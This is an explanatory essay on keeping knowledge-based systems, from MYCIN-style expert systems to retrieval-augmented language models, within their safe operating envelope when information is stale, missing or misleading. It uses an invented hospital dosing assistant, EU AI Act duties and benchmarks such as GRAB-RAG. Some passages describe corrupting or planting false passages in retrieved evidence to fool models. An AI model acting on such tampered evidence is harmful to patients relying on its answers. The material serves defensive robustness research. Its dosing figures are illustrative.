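# Keeping knowledge-based systems inside their safe operating envelope when information is poor

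## What an operating envelope is, and why poor information breaks it

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which tests and analysis have shown that a system meets its stated safety and error limits. The idea comes from aviation, but it applies to any machine that works well in some conditions and badly in others. This includes knowledge-based systems, which answer or act by reasoning from stored or retrieved knowledge, such as rules, records or documents. Examples include the medical advice programs of the 1970s and language models that search a hospital's files before they answer. When the information behind an answer is old, missing, contradictory or false, such a system can exit its envelope, whether or not anyone notices, and keep giving answers that are worded just as confidently.

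### The envelope in aviation

SKYbrary's *Flight Envelope* (2025) defines an aircraft's flight envelope as the capabilities of its design in terms of airspeed and load factor or altitude. Load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, and pilots quote it in g. Engineers plot load factor against airspeed and draw a closed curve around the permitted region. The US airworthiness rule reproduced in Pilotfriend's *Sec. 25.333* requires the aircraft to be strong enough at every combination of speed and load on and within that curve. A speed and a load that are each acceptable alone can be dangerous together.

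The limits a pilot sees are set below the point where the aircraft breaks. According to AOPA's *By The Book*, the never-exceed speed, marked by the red line on the airspeed indicator, may be at most 0.9 times VD, which Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* describes as the aircraft's high-speed test limit. If VD is 200 knots, the red line can be no higher than 180. According to Vector's *Outside the Limits* (2019), an article from New Zealand's aviation authority, the structure may deform beyond its normal load limit and may break beyond its ultimate load, which is generally 50 percent higher. A wing with a limit of 3.8 g would therefore have an ultimate load of 5.7 g.

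Touring Machine Company's *Vg Diagram*, a reprint from the US pilots' handbook, explains that each aircraft has its own diagram, valid at a certain weight and altitude. Adding cargo moves the curve, but nothing on the airspeed indicator changes. Weather can put even a careful pilot outside the envelope, and Flying magazine warns that many pilots don't realize this. Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a textbook chapter, adds that vertical gusts can load an aircraft at least as heavily as its manoeuvres do.

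Bad information can push a knowledge-based system outside its operating envelope, much as a gust can push an aircraft outside its flight envelope. But the axes of a flight envelope are physical quantities that instruments can measure, while a knowledge-based system takes in claims about the world, such as that a patient weighs 70 kg or that a protocol is in force. These claims can be well formed and plausible but still false, and no instrument can directly measure whether a claim is true.

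*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) defines staying inside the envelope through the example of a car's automatic emergency brake. Let S, the safety envelope, be the set of known safe states, and let EB be the effect of the braking system. The brake is safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any state in S leads only to states in S. The condition does not guarantee safety if the car starts outside S or if S itself is wrong, and the paper lists doubt about the envelope among the uncertainties in such systems. Designers of automated cars list the operating conditions in an operational design domain (ODD). A similar list for a medical assistant would have to cover claims as well as circumstances, including whose records they come from, how old the records are, and who checked them.

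### Where poor information gets in

Take an invented hospital assistant that answers drug-dosing questions; every rule and number for it is illustrative. Suppose its builders write it as an expert system. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define that as a program that applies substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems, and they add that its success often comes from its narrow focus. The assistant has three rules:

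1. If the kidney test reads below 30, then kidney function is low.
2. If kidney function is low and the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, then clearance is slow.
3. If clearance is slow, then halve the standard dose; otherwise give the standard dose.

The program starts from its goal, a dose, and looks for a rule that produces one. It finds rule 3, which depends on clearance. Rule 2 determines clearance from kidney function, and rule 1 determines kidney function from a test result. No rule produces a test result, so the program asks the user, who types 25. The program then applies rules 1, 2 and 3 in turn, concluding that kidney function is low, that clearance is slow, and that the standard 400 mg dose should be reduced to 200 mg.

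This is backward chaining, the method of MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford built in the mid-1970s to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a consultation program that combines changing patient data with a fixed store of facts and judgements. Either can be poor. If the user of the dosing assistant types 52 instead of 25, every rule works as its author intended, but the patient gets 400 mg. Faults in the fixed store are harder to notice. MYCIN's rules stayed the same while medicine advanced, and a National Academies volume calls its medical knowledge dated, though it also reports that the system's conclusions equalled those of infectious-disease specialists in quality.

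A rule can also rest on an assumption that nobody wrote down. Douglas Lenat's mid-1980s lecture *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* gives the example of a rule that if the doctor asks whether the patient has X and the patient answers yes, then the patient has X. The rule fails when a patient lies, so the person maintaining the system adds an "unless" clause, and later another. Stefik (1982), in *Organization of Expert Systems Tutorial*, describes a more general problem for programs that interpret data. The data may be missing, erroneous, extraneous or seemingly contradictory, so the program has to hypothesize which data are believable, and its interpretation will be unreliable where the data are unreliable.

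Suppose the builders instead use a language model with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that dates from 2020. They first split the hospital's protocols and records into passages and index them. When a nurse asks a question, a search program returns the few passages that best match it. Software puts the question, those passages and an instruction to answer from them into the model's input, and the model writes the answer.

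In *GRIP* (2026), the answer Y should follow P(Y | Q, E), its probability given the question Q and the evidence E. *GRIP* reports that models often under-use the retrieved text and rely on what they learned in training, even when the two conflict, so their answers are closer to P(Y | Q). In the nurse's case, the question may contain a wrong weight, the store may hold a withdrawn protocol, the search may miss the relevant passage, someone may alter a passage on its way to the model, and the model may override a correct passage with what it learned in training.

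### Brittleness

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argue that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules are enough for an expert system to be competent at many useful tasks, because those tasks are narrow. But such a system is brittle. It performs well up to the limit of its knowledge, and then its performance drops steeply. They say people have the same difficulty, but stay competent over a broader range and decline more gradually beyond it, because they can draw on layers of more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can still reason from general electronics, look for a break, or turn the circuit off and on.

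The 1987 paper illustrates the fall with a program for diagnosing skin diseases. Given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, the program might conclude that the car has measles. Stanford Magazine's obituary of Lenat, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), describes a program actually diagnosing his Chevy in the 1980s, a story he loved to tell. But the paper presents the case only as a supposition, so it is safer to treat it as a thought experiment than as a test result. Lenat's lecture includes a similar joke in which MYCIN, asked to help treat a broken bicycle, reports which kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely has.

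The program could not detect that a car was outside its subject because it never tests whether the patient is alive. If the user reports spots and gives their colour as red, the answers match a rule that concludes measles. The experts who supplied the rules never thought to say that only living things get diseases, because this is obvious to a dermatologist. The program also cannot answer "This is not a skin disease", because none of its rules reach that conclusion. As Lenat explains in the lecture, an expert system of this kind has no knowledge of doctors, patients or diseases. It moves symbols around according to rules, and it uses the same symbol for spots on skin and spots of rust on a car.

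John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had made the point in general terms in 1983, when he wrote that expert systems "usually do not recognize their own limitations." *CYC* (1985), by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, quotes the passage. Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project to enter by hand the hundreds of thousands of things that everyone knows, so that a program could fall back on them. He and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less hard evidence for the value of broad knowledge than for that of specialized knowledge.

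Language models now have a great deal of general knowledge, and it is hard to imagine a good one diagnosing a car with measles. That doesn't mean they can tell when they are outside their envelope. A withdrawn dosing protocol is still about dosing, and general knowledge won't reveal that the pharmacy replaced page 4 in March. Bobrow and colleagues suggested asking of any expert system how well it does on a specific set of tasks. For a system that reads documents, that question has to cover the state of the documents too.

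### Four information conditions

The information condition describes whether the evidence for one question is complete, degraded, missing or misleading. For the invented assistant, the question might be how much of a drug to give one patient. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses nearly the same division in GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that tests a model on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading passages, so any change in behaviour comes from the passages, not the question.

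| Condition | State of the evidence | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Everything the answer needs is present and true | The search returns the current protocol, and the record holds today's kidney test |
| Degraded | Some of it is damaged, but the right answer still follows | The protocol is a poor scan, but the line for this patient is legible |
| Missing | No answer follows from what is there | The file contains no kidney test |
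| Misleading | The evidence supports a wrong answer | The search returns a withdrawn protocol with twice the current dose |

Degraded information is easy to confuse with missing information. *CLADE* (2026) deals with passages that are true but too coarse. Suppose the record says that the patient takes a blood thinner, and the right dose depends on which one. The passage is accurate and on topic, but the evidence counts as missing because the dose can't be determined from it. *CLADE* finds that this kind of partial relevance is enough to make a model answer when it should decline.

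Abstention means declining to answer or act, and coverage is the share of questions the system answers. For example, if the assistant receives 1,000 questions in a week and declines 80, its coverage is 92 percent. A system that declines everything makes no errors but is useless, so abstention is valuable only to the extent that the system abstains when information is poor and answers otherwise.

The mix of conditions can also change. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases builders used to develop or test a system and the cases it now meets. For example, the hospital might open a children's ward or start revising its protocols faster than clerks can index them. Rueß and Burton point out that such shifts bring conditions that nobody considered during design. The assistant's behaviour then looks the same from the outside, but the old test results no longer apply, as with the aircraft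 carrying extra cargo.

### Judging the evidence from the evidence

A pilot can tell from instruments where the aircraft is in its envelope. Instruments can fail, but the airspeed indicator is at least separate from the wing. A knowledge-based system has to judge whether it is inside its envelope partly from the same information it reasons from, which may be poor. This is the central difficulty of the subject, and part of it is logical.

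The nurse at the hospital asks the same question on Monday and Tuesday, and the search returns the same protocol both times. The protocol is in force on Monday, but by Tuesday the pharmacy has withdrawn it and nobody has updated the store. A check that reads only the question and the passages receives identical input on both days, so it has no basis for accepting the protocol on Monday and rejecting it on Tuesday. A better model would not help, because the missing information has to come from outside the passages, such as from a list of withdrawals or a call to the pharmacy.

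Bad evidence often leaves signs that something is wrong, but a system may fail to detect them. After a search, a RAG system can answer, search again, widen the search to the live web or abstain. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) argues that retrieval itself does not show which of these to choose, and that the system cannot rely on the model to identify a gap in the evidence.

Misleading passages are harder still. In GRAB-RAG, models explicitly told to abstain when the evidence fell short answered at most 3 percent of questions whose answer was missing from the passages, but between 13.6 and 74.3 percent when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer. These were small models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and the rates may well differ for larger ones. If the same rates applied to the assistant, and in one week 40 questions met missing evidence and another 40 met misleading evidence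 (illustrative figures), it would answer at most about one of the first group and between 5 and 30 of the second. Staff who tested the assistant only by removing documents would wrongly conclude that it reliably abstains when the evidence is poor.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested one small RAG system by corrupting passages after the search had returned them. The system was fooled 0.4 percent of the time with no corrupted passages, and 35.7, 54.0 and 72.0 percent of the time with one, two and three. It also abstained more often when passages were corrupted, but useless passages had the same effect, so a refusal was a poor sign of tampering. The corruption came from rule-based edits that left inconsistencies in the text. It remains unknown whether smoother falsehoods written by a language model would fool the system more often.

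In that experiment, the model's stored knowledge did not act as a check on the retrieved text. Told to answer only from that text, the model abstained on all 147 runs with off-topic passages, although it plainly had the facts. *GRIP* describes models that do the opposite and rely on stored knowledge even when the evidence contradicts it. The instruction and the choice of model may explain the difference, but both behaviors are unsafe. A model that sets its stored knowledge aside cannot use it to detect a false passage. If the model instead prefers its stored knowledge, it will ignore the retrieved update to a protocol that changed last month, which is just the kind of case for which people use RAG.

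### Predicting an exit and bounding what follows

Since some exits will get past any check on the evidence, we need both to predict exits and to bound the system's behaviour after one, including one that nobody predicted. Predicting an exit means estimating, early enough to act, that the system is leaving its envelope or soon will. In an aircraft, the red line shows the pilot that the edge is near, and the strength margin above the limit load reduces the damage when a gust carries the aircraft over it anyway.

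For the dosing assistant, prediction might be an alarm that sounds when the share of old protocols in the search results starts to climb. A bound might be a separate program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum for the drug. The alarm depends on signals from the document store, so a false date on a protocol can keep it from sounding. The dose limit doesn't use the protocols, so a false one can't affect it, but it checks only the size of the dose. If the maximum is 400 mg and a patient's kidney function calls for 200 mg, the limit still allows 400 mg.

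## Writing the envelope down

An alarm or a dose limit needs a boundary, and somebody has to decide where it lies. Writing an envelope down means turning a general worry, such as that the assistant might use an old protocol, into a limit that staff or software can check. The work has five steps:

1. List the harms the system could cause.
2. For each harm, list the conditions that make it more likely.
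3. For each condition, choose a variable that someone can measure.
4. Set a limit on that variable.
5. Name the action to take when the variable crosses the limit.

The list starts with harms because a team that starts with the system's purpose tends to write down only what the system should do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example from automated driving. A system requirement might be that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement might be that it never crosses a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement by cutting in front of a motorcyclist. The safety requirement forbids that and sets a numerical limit that a test engineer can check.

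### Operational design domains

An automated car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which its makers intend it to function safely. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016. The conditions include fixed features, such as the type of road and its permanent signs; changing conditions, such as weather, light and traffic; and things that move, such as pedestrians. Standards arrange these in a tree, from general headings down to specific features. A simple ODD might permit driving on motorways with painted lanes, in daylight, when there is no snow.

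The ODD limits when the car may drive itself. If the car meets an unmarked road and its makers have no evidence that it drives reliably on such roads, it should not engage the automated mode, or should promptly start a fallback, such as a manoeuvre that stops it with as little risk as possible. Operators should also exclude roads that exceed the car's abilities from its network, so that it doesn't meet them during a journey.

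A car must recognize the conditions around it to obey its ODD, and it can fail at this too. Ünal's team, which includes engineers at Volkswagen, collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions: 96 features of the scenery, 55 road markings, 42 "trigger conditions" such as signs that are hard to read, 27 traffic signs and 12 kinds of weather. They tested whether general models that take both images and text could name the conditions without special training. The photographs show each condition clearly, mostly in daylight, and the score counts the conditions a model recognized but not its false alarms. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that a model can recognize a faded sign at night.

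Khlaaf proposed extending the ODD from cars to AI systems in general. Her version has five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" through which a hazard arises (such as the input data or the interface), protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at risk. Assessors work through combinations of these and record the hazards they find. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data represented some groups poorly, so it may misclassify a cancer on non-white skin as benign. Her template lists this hazard as 2B, meaning critical severity and probable frequency. The assessors then add safeguards, rate the hazard again, and repeat until they have removed all undesirable risk.

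This is a thorough way to do the first two steps, but the categories have no measurable limits. For example, a team that has listed "human health, end user, input data" still doesn't know how old a kidney test is allowed to be.

### The dosing assistant's envelope

The invented hospital assistant draws on the hospital's formulary (its list of approved drugs and their doses), a library of treatment guidelines, and the patient's record. It answers each question with a dose and the passages that support it. The limits and figures given for it here are illustrative and are not clinical advice.

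The assistant's builders list four harms: an overdose, an underdose, an allergic reaction, and treatment that starts late because the assistant gave no answer. Delay belongs on the list because every limit on the assistant makes it more likely. A team that leaves it out can make the system look safer just by shrinking the envelope.

Next, the builders ask what makes each harm more likely. An overdose is more likely if the formulary entry is out of date, if the recorded weight is too high, or if the patient's kidney function has declined since the last test. The formulary and the guidelines supply some of these conditions, but only the pharmacists know others. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the search for such constraints as a separate design step. It classifies each constraint by whether it has been written down, whether it is known in advance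 or arises during use, and whether it is mandatory or only guidance. In the paper's healthcare case, clinical practice requirements can be mandatory, while optional handbooks only guide the system.

The first list will probably be incomplete. In another of their cases, an audit office already had written assessment criteria, but inconsistencies in them became apparent only when auditors worked with the model. The office then refined the criteria. The dosing assistant's builders should expect the same and treat the table below as a first version.

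| Condition | Variable | Illustrative limit | Action when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | Kind of question and patient's age | The dose of one formulary drug for one adult | Decline and refer the nurse to the pharmacist |
| Age of sources | Time since the pharmacy last reviewed the document | At most 12 months | Leave the passage out; decline if too little remains |
| Weight | Time since someone weighed the patient | At most 7 days | Ask the nurse to weigh the patient |
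| Kidney function | Time since the last test | At most 48 hours | Ask for a new test |
| Allergies | Content of the allergy field | Any entry, including "none known" | Ask the nurse to check with the patient |
| Agreement between sources | Gap between the formulary dose and the guideline dose | At most 10 percent of the lower dose | Withhold the dose and send both passages to the pharmacist |
| Provenance | Match between the document's fingerprint and the pharmacy's register | Exact match | Discard the passage and alert whoever maintains the store |

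A document's provenance is where it came from and who has changed it. The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes the code. The allergy row is there because an empty field and an entry of "none known" mean different things, and software that treats both as "no allergies" misleads its users when the information is missing.

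Suppose a nurse asks what dose to give an adult whose kidney test, taken 30 hours earlier, reads 25. The record holds a recent weight and an allergy entry. Both documents are current, match the register and give 200 mg. Every variable is within its limit, so the assistant answers. If the nurse asks again 24 hours later and nobody has repeated the test, the result is 54 hours old. The assistant then asks for a new test, even though the documents are the same and the right dose may well be too.

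When the table's variables v₁ to vₙ have numerical limits l₁ to lₙ, the assistant is inside its envelope if vᵢ ≤ lᵢ for every i. This region is a rectangle with two variables and a box with more. But a box is often the wrong shape, because the safe limit on one variable can depend on another, as a plane's safe speed depends on its load. A kidney test 40 hours old may be recent enough for most drugs but too old for a drug whose toxic dose is only slightly above its effective dose. The builders can cut that corner off the box with a joint limit, such as 12 hours for drugs of this kind. Seven rows make 21 pairs, so the builders will have to choose which to examine, and the list of harms can guide them.

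The 48-hour limit is a guess. To justify it, the builders would have to test the assistant on older and older results and find the age at which its errors exceed what the hospital accepts.

### Conditions that software can't read

While the assistant is running, software can read a document's review date, check that the record contains a weight, and compare two doses. It can't check whether a protocol is correct, whether the weight belongs to this patient, or whether the nurse forgot to mention a drug the patient takes at home. The conditions it can't check are often the ones that matter most. For example, whether a protocol is correct matters more than its review date, because an old protocol may still be right and one the pharmacy reviewed yesterday may contain a misprint.

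The text alone isn't enough to answer such questions, as with the protocol that the pharmacy withdrew between Monday and Tuesday. The builders therefore need a proxy, a variable that software can read and that tends to change with the one it can't read. In the table, the review date is a proxy for whether a document is still in force, and agreement between sources is a proxy for whether a dose is right.

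A proxy such as the 12-month limit can admit withdrawn protocols and exclude ones still in force. Suppose the store holds 1,000 protocols, of which 950 are in force and 50 are withdrawn. Under the limit, 900 of the protocols in force pass, and so do 20 of the withdrawn ones. This reduces the share of withdrawn protocols from 5 percent of the whole store to 2.2 percent (20 of 920) of those the assistant may use, but it also excludes 50 protocols that are still in force.

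Now suppose the builders tighten the age limit to 6 months, so that 500 protocols in force and 10 withdrawn ones pass. The withdrawn share is 10 of 510, or 2.0 percent. The tighter limit excludes another 400 good protocols but barely lowers the withdrawn share, because among protocols less than a year old, age is a poor guide to withdrawal. A list of withdrawals from the pharmacy would be a much better proxy, since it would catch every withdrawal the pharmacy had recorded without rejecting any good protocols. It would still miss any withdrawal the pharmacy forgot to add.

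Agreement between sources has a different weakness, which is that one source may have copied the other. Suppose the formulary and the guideline library are each wrong about 5 percent of drugs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.25 percent of drugs (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), and they mislead the assistant only if they also give roughly the same wrong dose. But if the library's editors copied their doses from the formulary, the two sources always agree, and they are wrong together about 5 percent of drugs. A program that only compares the two doses can't distinguish a confirmed dose from a copied one. The builders would have to find out where each source got its figures, so the provenance row should eventually cover the origin of a dose as well as the integrity of the file.

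### Envelopes for general-purpose models

Khlaaf argues that most AI assessments cover a system's general properties but not the conditions in which it will operate. Without an operational design domain (ODD), she says, the people who design or deploy the system can't know when it stops behaving as intended or leaves its safety envelope. An overall score would not show that a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city roads or in bad weather.

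The dosing assistant shows why this matters. Suppose that, before anyone limits it to adults, it answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. It gets 873 of the 900 questions about adults right (97 percent), but only 77 of the 100 about children. The hospital sees only the overall figure of 95 percent. It then opens a children's ward, and half of all questions are now about children. If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 87 percent, which the hospital could not have predicted from the original figure. With a limit to adults, the first question about a child would have counted as an exit from the envelope.

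But that limit exists only because someone thought of age. If dialysis also makes the assistant unreliable and nobody suspected it, the table has no row for dialysis, and the exit goes unnoticed. Khlaaf therefore argues convincingly that assessments need a written envelope, but having one doesn't ensure that its owners will notice every exit. A statistical comparison with the test questions might catch an unfamiliar case without a written list, though it would show only that the question was unusual, not that the answer was unsafe.

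The main objection to writing the envelope down is that nobody can list the conditions for everything a general-purpose model might do. The same model may write a poem, fix a program and advise on a dose within an hour. Khlaaf agrees that the number of applications has made evaluating such models intractable, but she argues that nobody should start by trying to evaluate a model for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no certificate for a "generic" vehicle. By analogy, a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

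The objection is weaker than it appears, because engineers write ODDs for cars even though the number of possible driving situations is enormous. If each of the 232 conditions that Ünal and colleagues used could be present or absent independently, there would be 2²³², or about 7 × 10⁶⁹, combinations. Many of these are impossible, but nobody could test even a small fraction of the rest. An ODD restricts where the car may drive, so engineers need evidence only about the situations it permits. A hospital can similarly restrict a general-purpose model to dosing questions about adults.

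Khlaaf's answer works less well when nobody fixes the use in advance. Users of a public chatbot decide what to use it for, and a list of intended uses won't stop someone from asking about a dose. The supplier then needs a component that recognizes and refuses questions outside the list, and that component will make mistakes too. Each use also needs its own assessment, so if the hospital wants the assistant to draft discharge letters and sort incoming calls as well, it needs two more.

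Even for a narrow use, Khlaaf's ratings depend on how likely each hazard is, but her paper doesn't cover how to estimate those likelihoods. She calls failure probabilities in AI systems an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A complete assessment of one use can therefore still rest on guessed likelihoods.

On balance, writing a separate envelope for each use is practical where an organization, such as a hospital, controls what people use the model for. The supplier of an open chatbot can write envelopes for a few high-stakes uses, but many others will remain unassessed.

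### What EU law requires providers to declare

The EU AI Act of 2024 will require some companies to write down part of a system's operating envelope. Its heaviest duties fall on the providers of "high-risk" systems, who place them on the market or put them into service, rather than on the deployers, who use them. High-risk systems include certain systems for recruitment or credit decisions and some AI in regulated products.

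The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what a provider's instructions to deployers must contain. They must state the system's intended purpose and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels, and any that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. When appropriate, they must include performance figures for specific groups and specifications for the input data. For the dosing assistant, this could mean separate accuracy figures for adults and children, a warning about old kidney tests, and a list of the patient fields it needs.

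The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and its provider to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, in itself or in its environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one optional way to achieve this. The article sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the methods of measurement to benchmarks whose development the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

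These two articles cover harms, conditions and measured accuracy, but unlike the five steps, neither requires a numerical limit for each condition. A provider could truthfully declare that old kidney tests reduce accuracy without giving a maximum age for the tests.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places medical devices in the later group and notes that the dates won't move if the standards are delayed again. If the dosing assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, its provider has until August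 2028 to comply.

Even then, the duties may not apply in full, because the amendment allows limits on how Articles 9 to 15 apply where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. New protocols in the document store would probably not count as a design change, but they can still take the assistant outside its envelope.

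The amended Act also affects builders who start from someone else's model. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that the system must not be changed in this way. The dosing assistant's builders may therefore receive only part of what its suppliers know about where it fails, and will have to find the rest by testing.

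## Finding where the system fails by degrading its information

Builders can run a paired stress test to replace a guessed limit, such as 48 hours for a kidney test, with a tested one. They make only the evidence for each question worse, step by step, and record each time whether the system answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains. The results show where errors exceed the accepted level and whether the system abstains more often as the evidence gets worse.

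### The paired stress test

Suppose the hospital has records of 500 past patients who each had several kidney tests within a few days. The latest test determines each patient's right dose. The builders switch off the 48-hour rule and ask the dosing assistant for each patient's dose four times, first with the latest test and then with results from 24, 48 and 72 hours earlier. The model, instructions and documents stay the same each time. The results below are illustrative.

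| Kidney test supplied | Right dose | Wrong dose | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 470 | 2 | 28 |
| 24 hours earlier | 468 | 3 | 29 |
| 48 hours earlier | 461 | 9 | 30 |
| 72 hours earlier | 440 | 29 | 31 |

If the hospital accepts a wrong dose on at most 1 percent of questions, or 5 in 500, the assistant passes when the tests are 24 hours old but fails when they are 48 hours old. The age limit in its envelope is too loose. Refusals hardly increase as the tests get older, so the model isn't reacting to their age, and the builders need separate software to enforce the limit.

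Using the same patients throughout matters because some questions are harder than others. If the builders gave the system fresh test results for one group and old results for another, and the second group's questions were harder, the difference would look like an effect of the tests' age. Recording all three outcomes matters because a change that halves the wrong answers may also make the system decline questions it used to get right.

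Testers usually control the evidence by placing passages in the model's input themselves. This isolates the model's behaviour but leaves out the search program, which needs its own tests.

### GRAB-RAG

GRAB-RAG, the benchmark in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, applies the method to 1,000 questions. Half come from Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough for an answer, and half from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts. Every question comes with five passages:

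- Supportive: all five slots hold passages that contain the answer, with repeats where there are too few.
- Degraded: three slots hold such passages, and two hold passages that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- Missing: all five passages lack the answer.
- Misleading: one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four contain no answer.

A program makes a passage misleading by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one of the same kind. For a question about who sang a song, it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and the passage still read naturally. The program could make a clean swap for only 532 of the 1,000 questions, so the results for misleading passages cover only those.

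The study tested three models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), under five policies. The simplest gives the model no guidance on abstaining. An abstention instruction tells the model to abstain if the passages don't contain enough information, and a reasoning version has it first analyse step by step whether they do. The other two policies use the model's answer from memory, which is based only on its training. A conflict check compares this answer with the model's answer from the passages, and a contradiction check uses a second model to judge whether any passage contradicts it.

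| Policy | Misleading evidence: answered | Supportive evidence: answered | Supportive evidence: answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstention instruction | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

These are averages over the models and question sets. The two middle columns count all answers, right or wrong. The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly from supportive passages under the abstention instruction, which is why that policy scores zero.

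Under the abstention instruction, the models answered on average about 0.3 percent of questions when the evidence was missing and 41.6 percent when it was misleading. Of the answers based on misleading evidence, 63 percent repeated the planted falsehood and only 3 percent were correct. Reasoning before answering helped slightly, but it also made the models decline more questions they could have answered.

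The instruction loses some correct answers even when the evidence is good. On questions with supportive passages, it turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 45.8 percent of those answers had been right.

### How the conflict check works, and what it costs

The conflict check runs the model twice, with the passages and without them, and then applies four rules in order:

1. If the model abstains with the passages, abstain.
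2. If the model abstains without them, or rates its confidence below 50 out of 100, keep the answer from the passages.
3. If the two answers overlap enough, keep the answer from the passages.
4. Otherwise, abstain.

The overlap score is F1 = 2c / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of words in the two answers and c is the number they share. The system abstains when the score is below 0.8. If the dosing assistant used this check, it would correctly abstain on "200 mg" and "400 mg", which share one word and score 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5. But it would also abstain on "200 mg" and "200 mg twice daily", which name the same dose and score 2 × 2 / 6 = 0.67.

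Memory is a poor reference because, without passages, the models got only 12 percent of the 532 swappable questions right. When memory and passage disagree, memory may well be wrong, and the check then discards a correct answer. When the model has no answer from memory, the check has nothing to compare. Phi-4-mini declined 95 percent of HotpotQA questions without passages, and the check reduced the share of misleading questions it answered only from 13.6 to 13.0 percent. For Llama on Natural Questions, by contrast, the check reduced that share from 74.3 to 10.4 percent.

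The contradiction check keeps more of the good answers but fails when memory contains the same error as the false passage, because the passage then appears to confirm the error. Under this check, none of Llama's answers to misleading Natural Questions items was right.

Suppose the assistant gets 1,000 questions with good evidence and 20 with misleading evidence in a month (illustrative figures), and the study's averages apply. With the abstention instruction, it answers 793 of the questions with good evidence and about 8 of those with misleading evidence. With the conflict check, it answers 334 and about 3. The conflict check therefore prevents five or six answers based on misleading evidence, but it also refuses 459 more questions that had good evidence, or about 80 for each answer it prevents. Few hospitals would keep using such a system, and the study presents both checks as diagnostic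 tools, not as remedies. Both checks would do especially badly just after the pharmacy changed a dose, when the model's memory is out of date and the new protocol is right.

### Why a sufficiency check can't detect falsehood

The abstention instruction tells the model to judge whether the passages contain enough information. This test, s(Q, E), equals 1 if the evidence E supports an answer to the question Q and 0 if it doesn't. If a protocol gives the dose as 200 mg, s = 1. If someone changes the figure to 400 mg, s is still 1, because the protocol still supports exactly one answer. Since s doesn't depend on the true dose, a model that applied the test perfectly would accept both versions. Research on "sufficient context" has defined sufficiency precisely, but meeting that definition doesn't show that the evidence is true.

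This also explains why reasoning first helped so little. A model that reasons longer can apply the sufficiency test more carefully, but the false passage still passes. Models can sometimes notice that an altered passage is inconsistent, though a well-written falsehood would contain no inconsistency to notice. The study hypothesizes that models abstained on 81.7 percent of misleading HotpotQA questions but only 52.4 percent of those from Natural Questions because a swapped name is more likely to break a chain of several facts.

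The study's most important limit is that it tested no frontier models (the most capable ones available). It also used compressed versions of its three models, English questions with short answers, and falsehoods written by a rule-based program. A manual check of 200 swaps found 26 that made no sense, such as a brewery in place of an empire, but removing them didn't change the pattern. The misleading passage never appeared beside a true one, so the models had no chance to detect a disagreement between sources.

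### When true and false passages appear together

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with 959 multiple-choice questions and six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. One type of question asks for a US state's minimum wage on a given date, such as California's on 1 January 2015. A gold passage gives the right figure. An out-of-scope passage correctly gives the figure for 2016, and a false passage claims that the 2016 figure applied in 2015. The out-of-scope and false passages lead to the same wrong answer.

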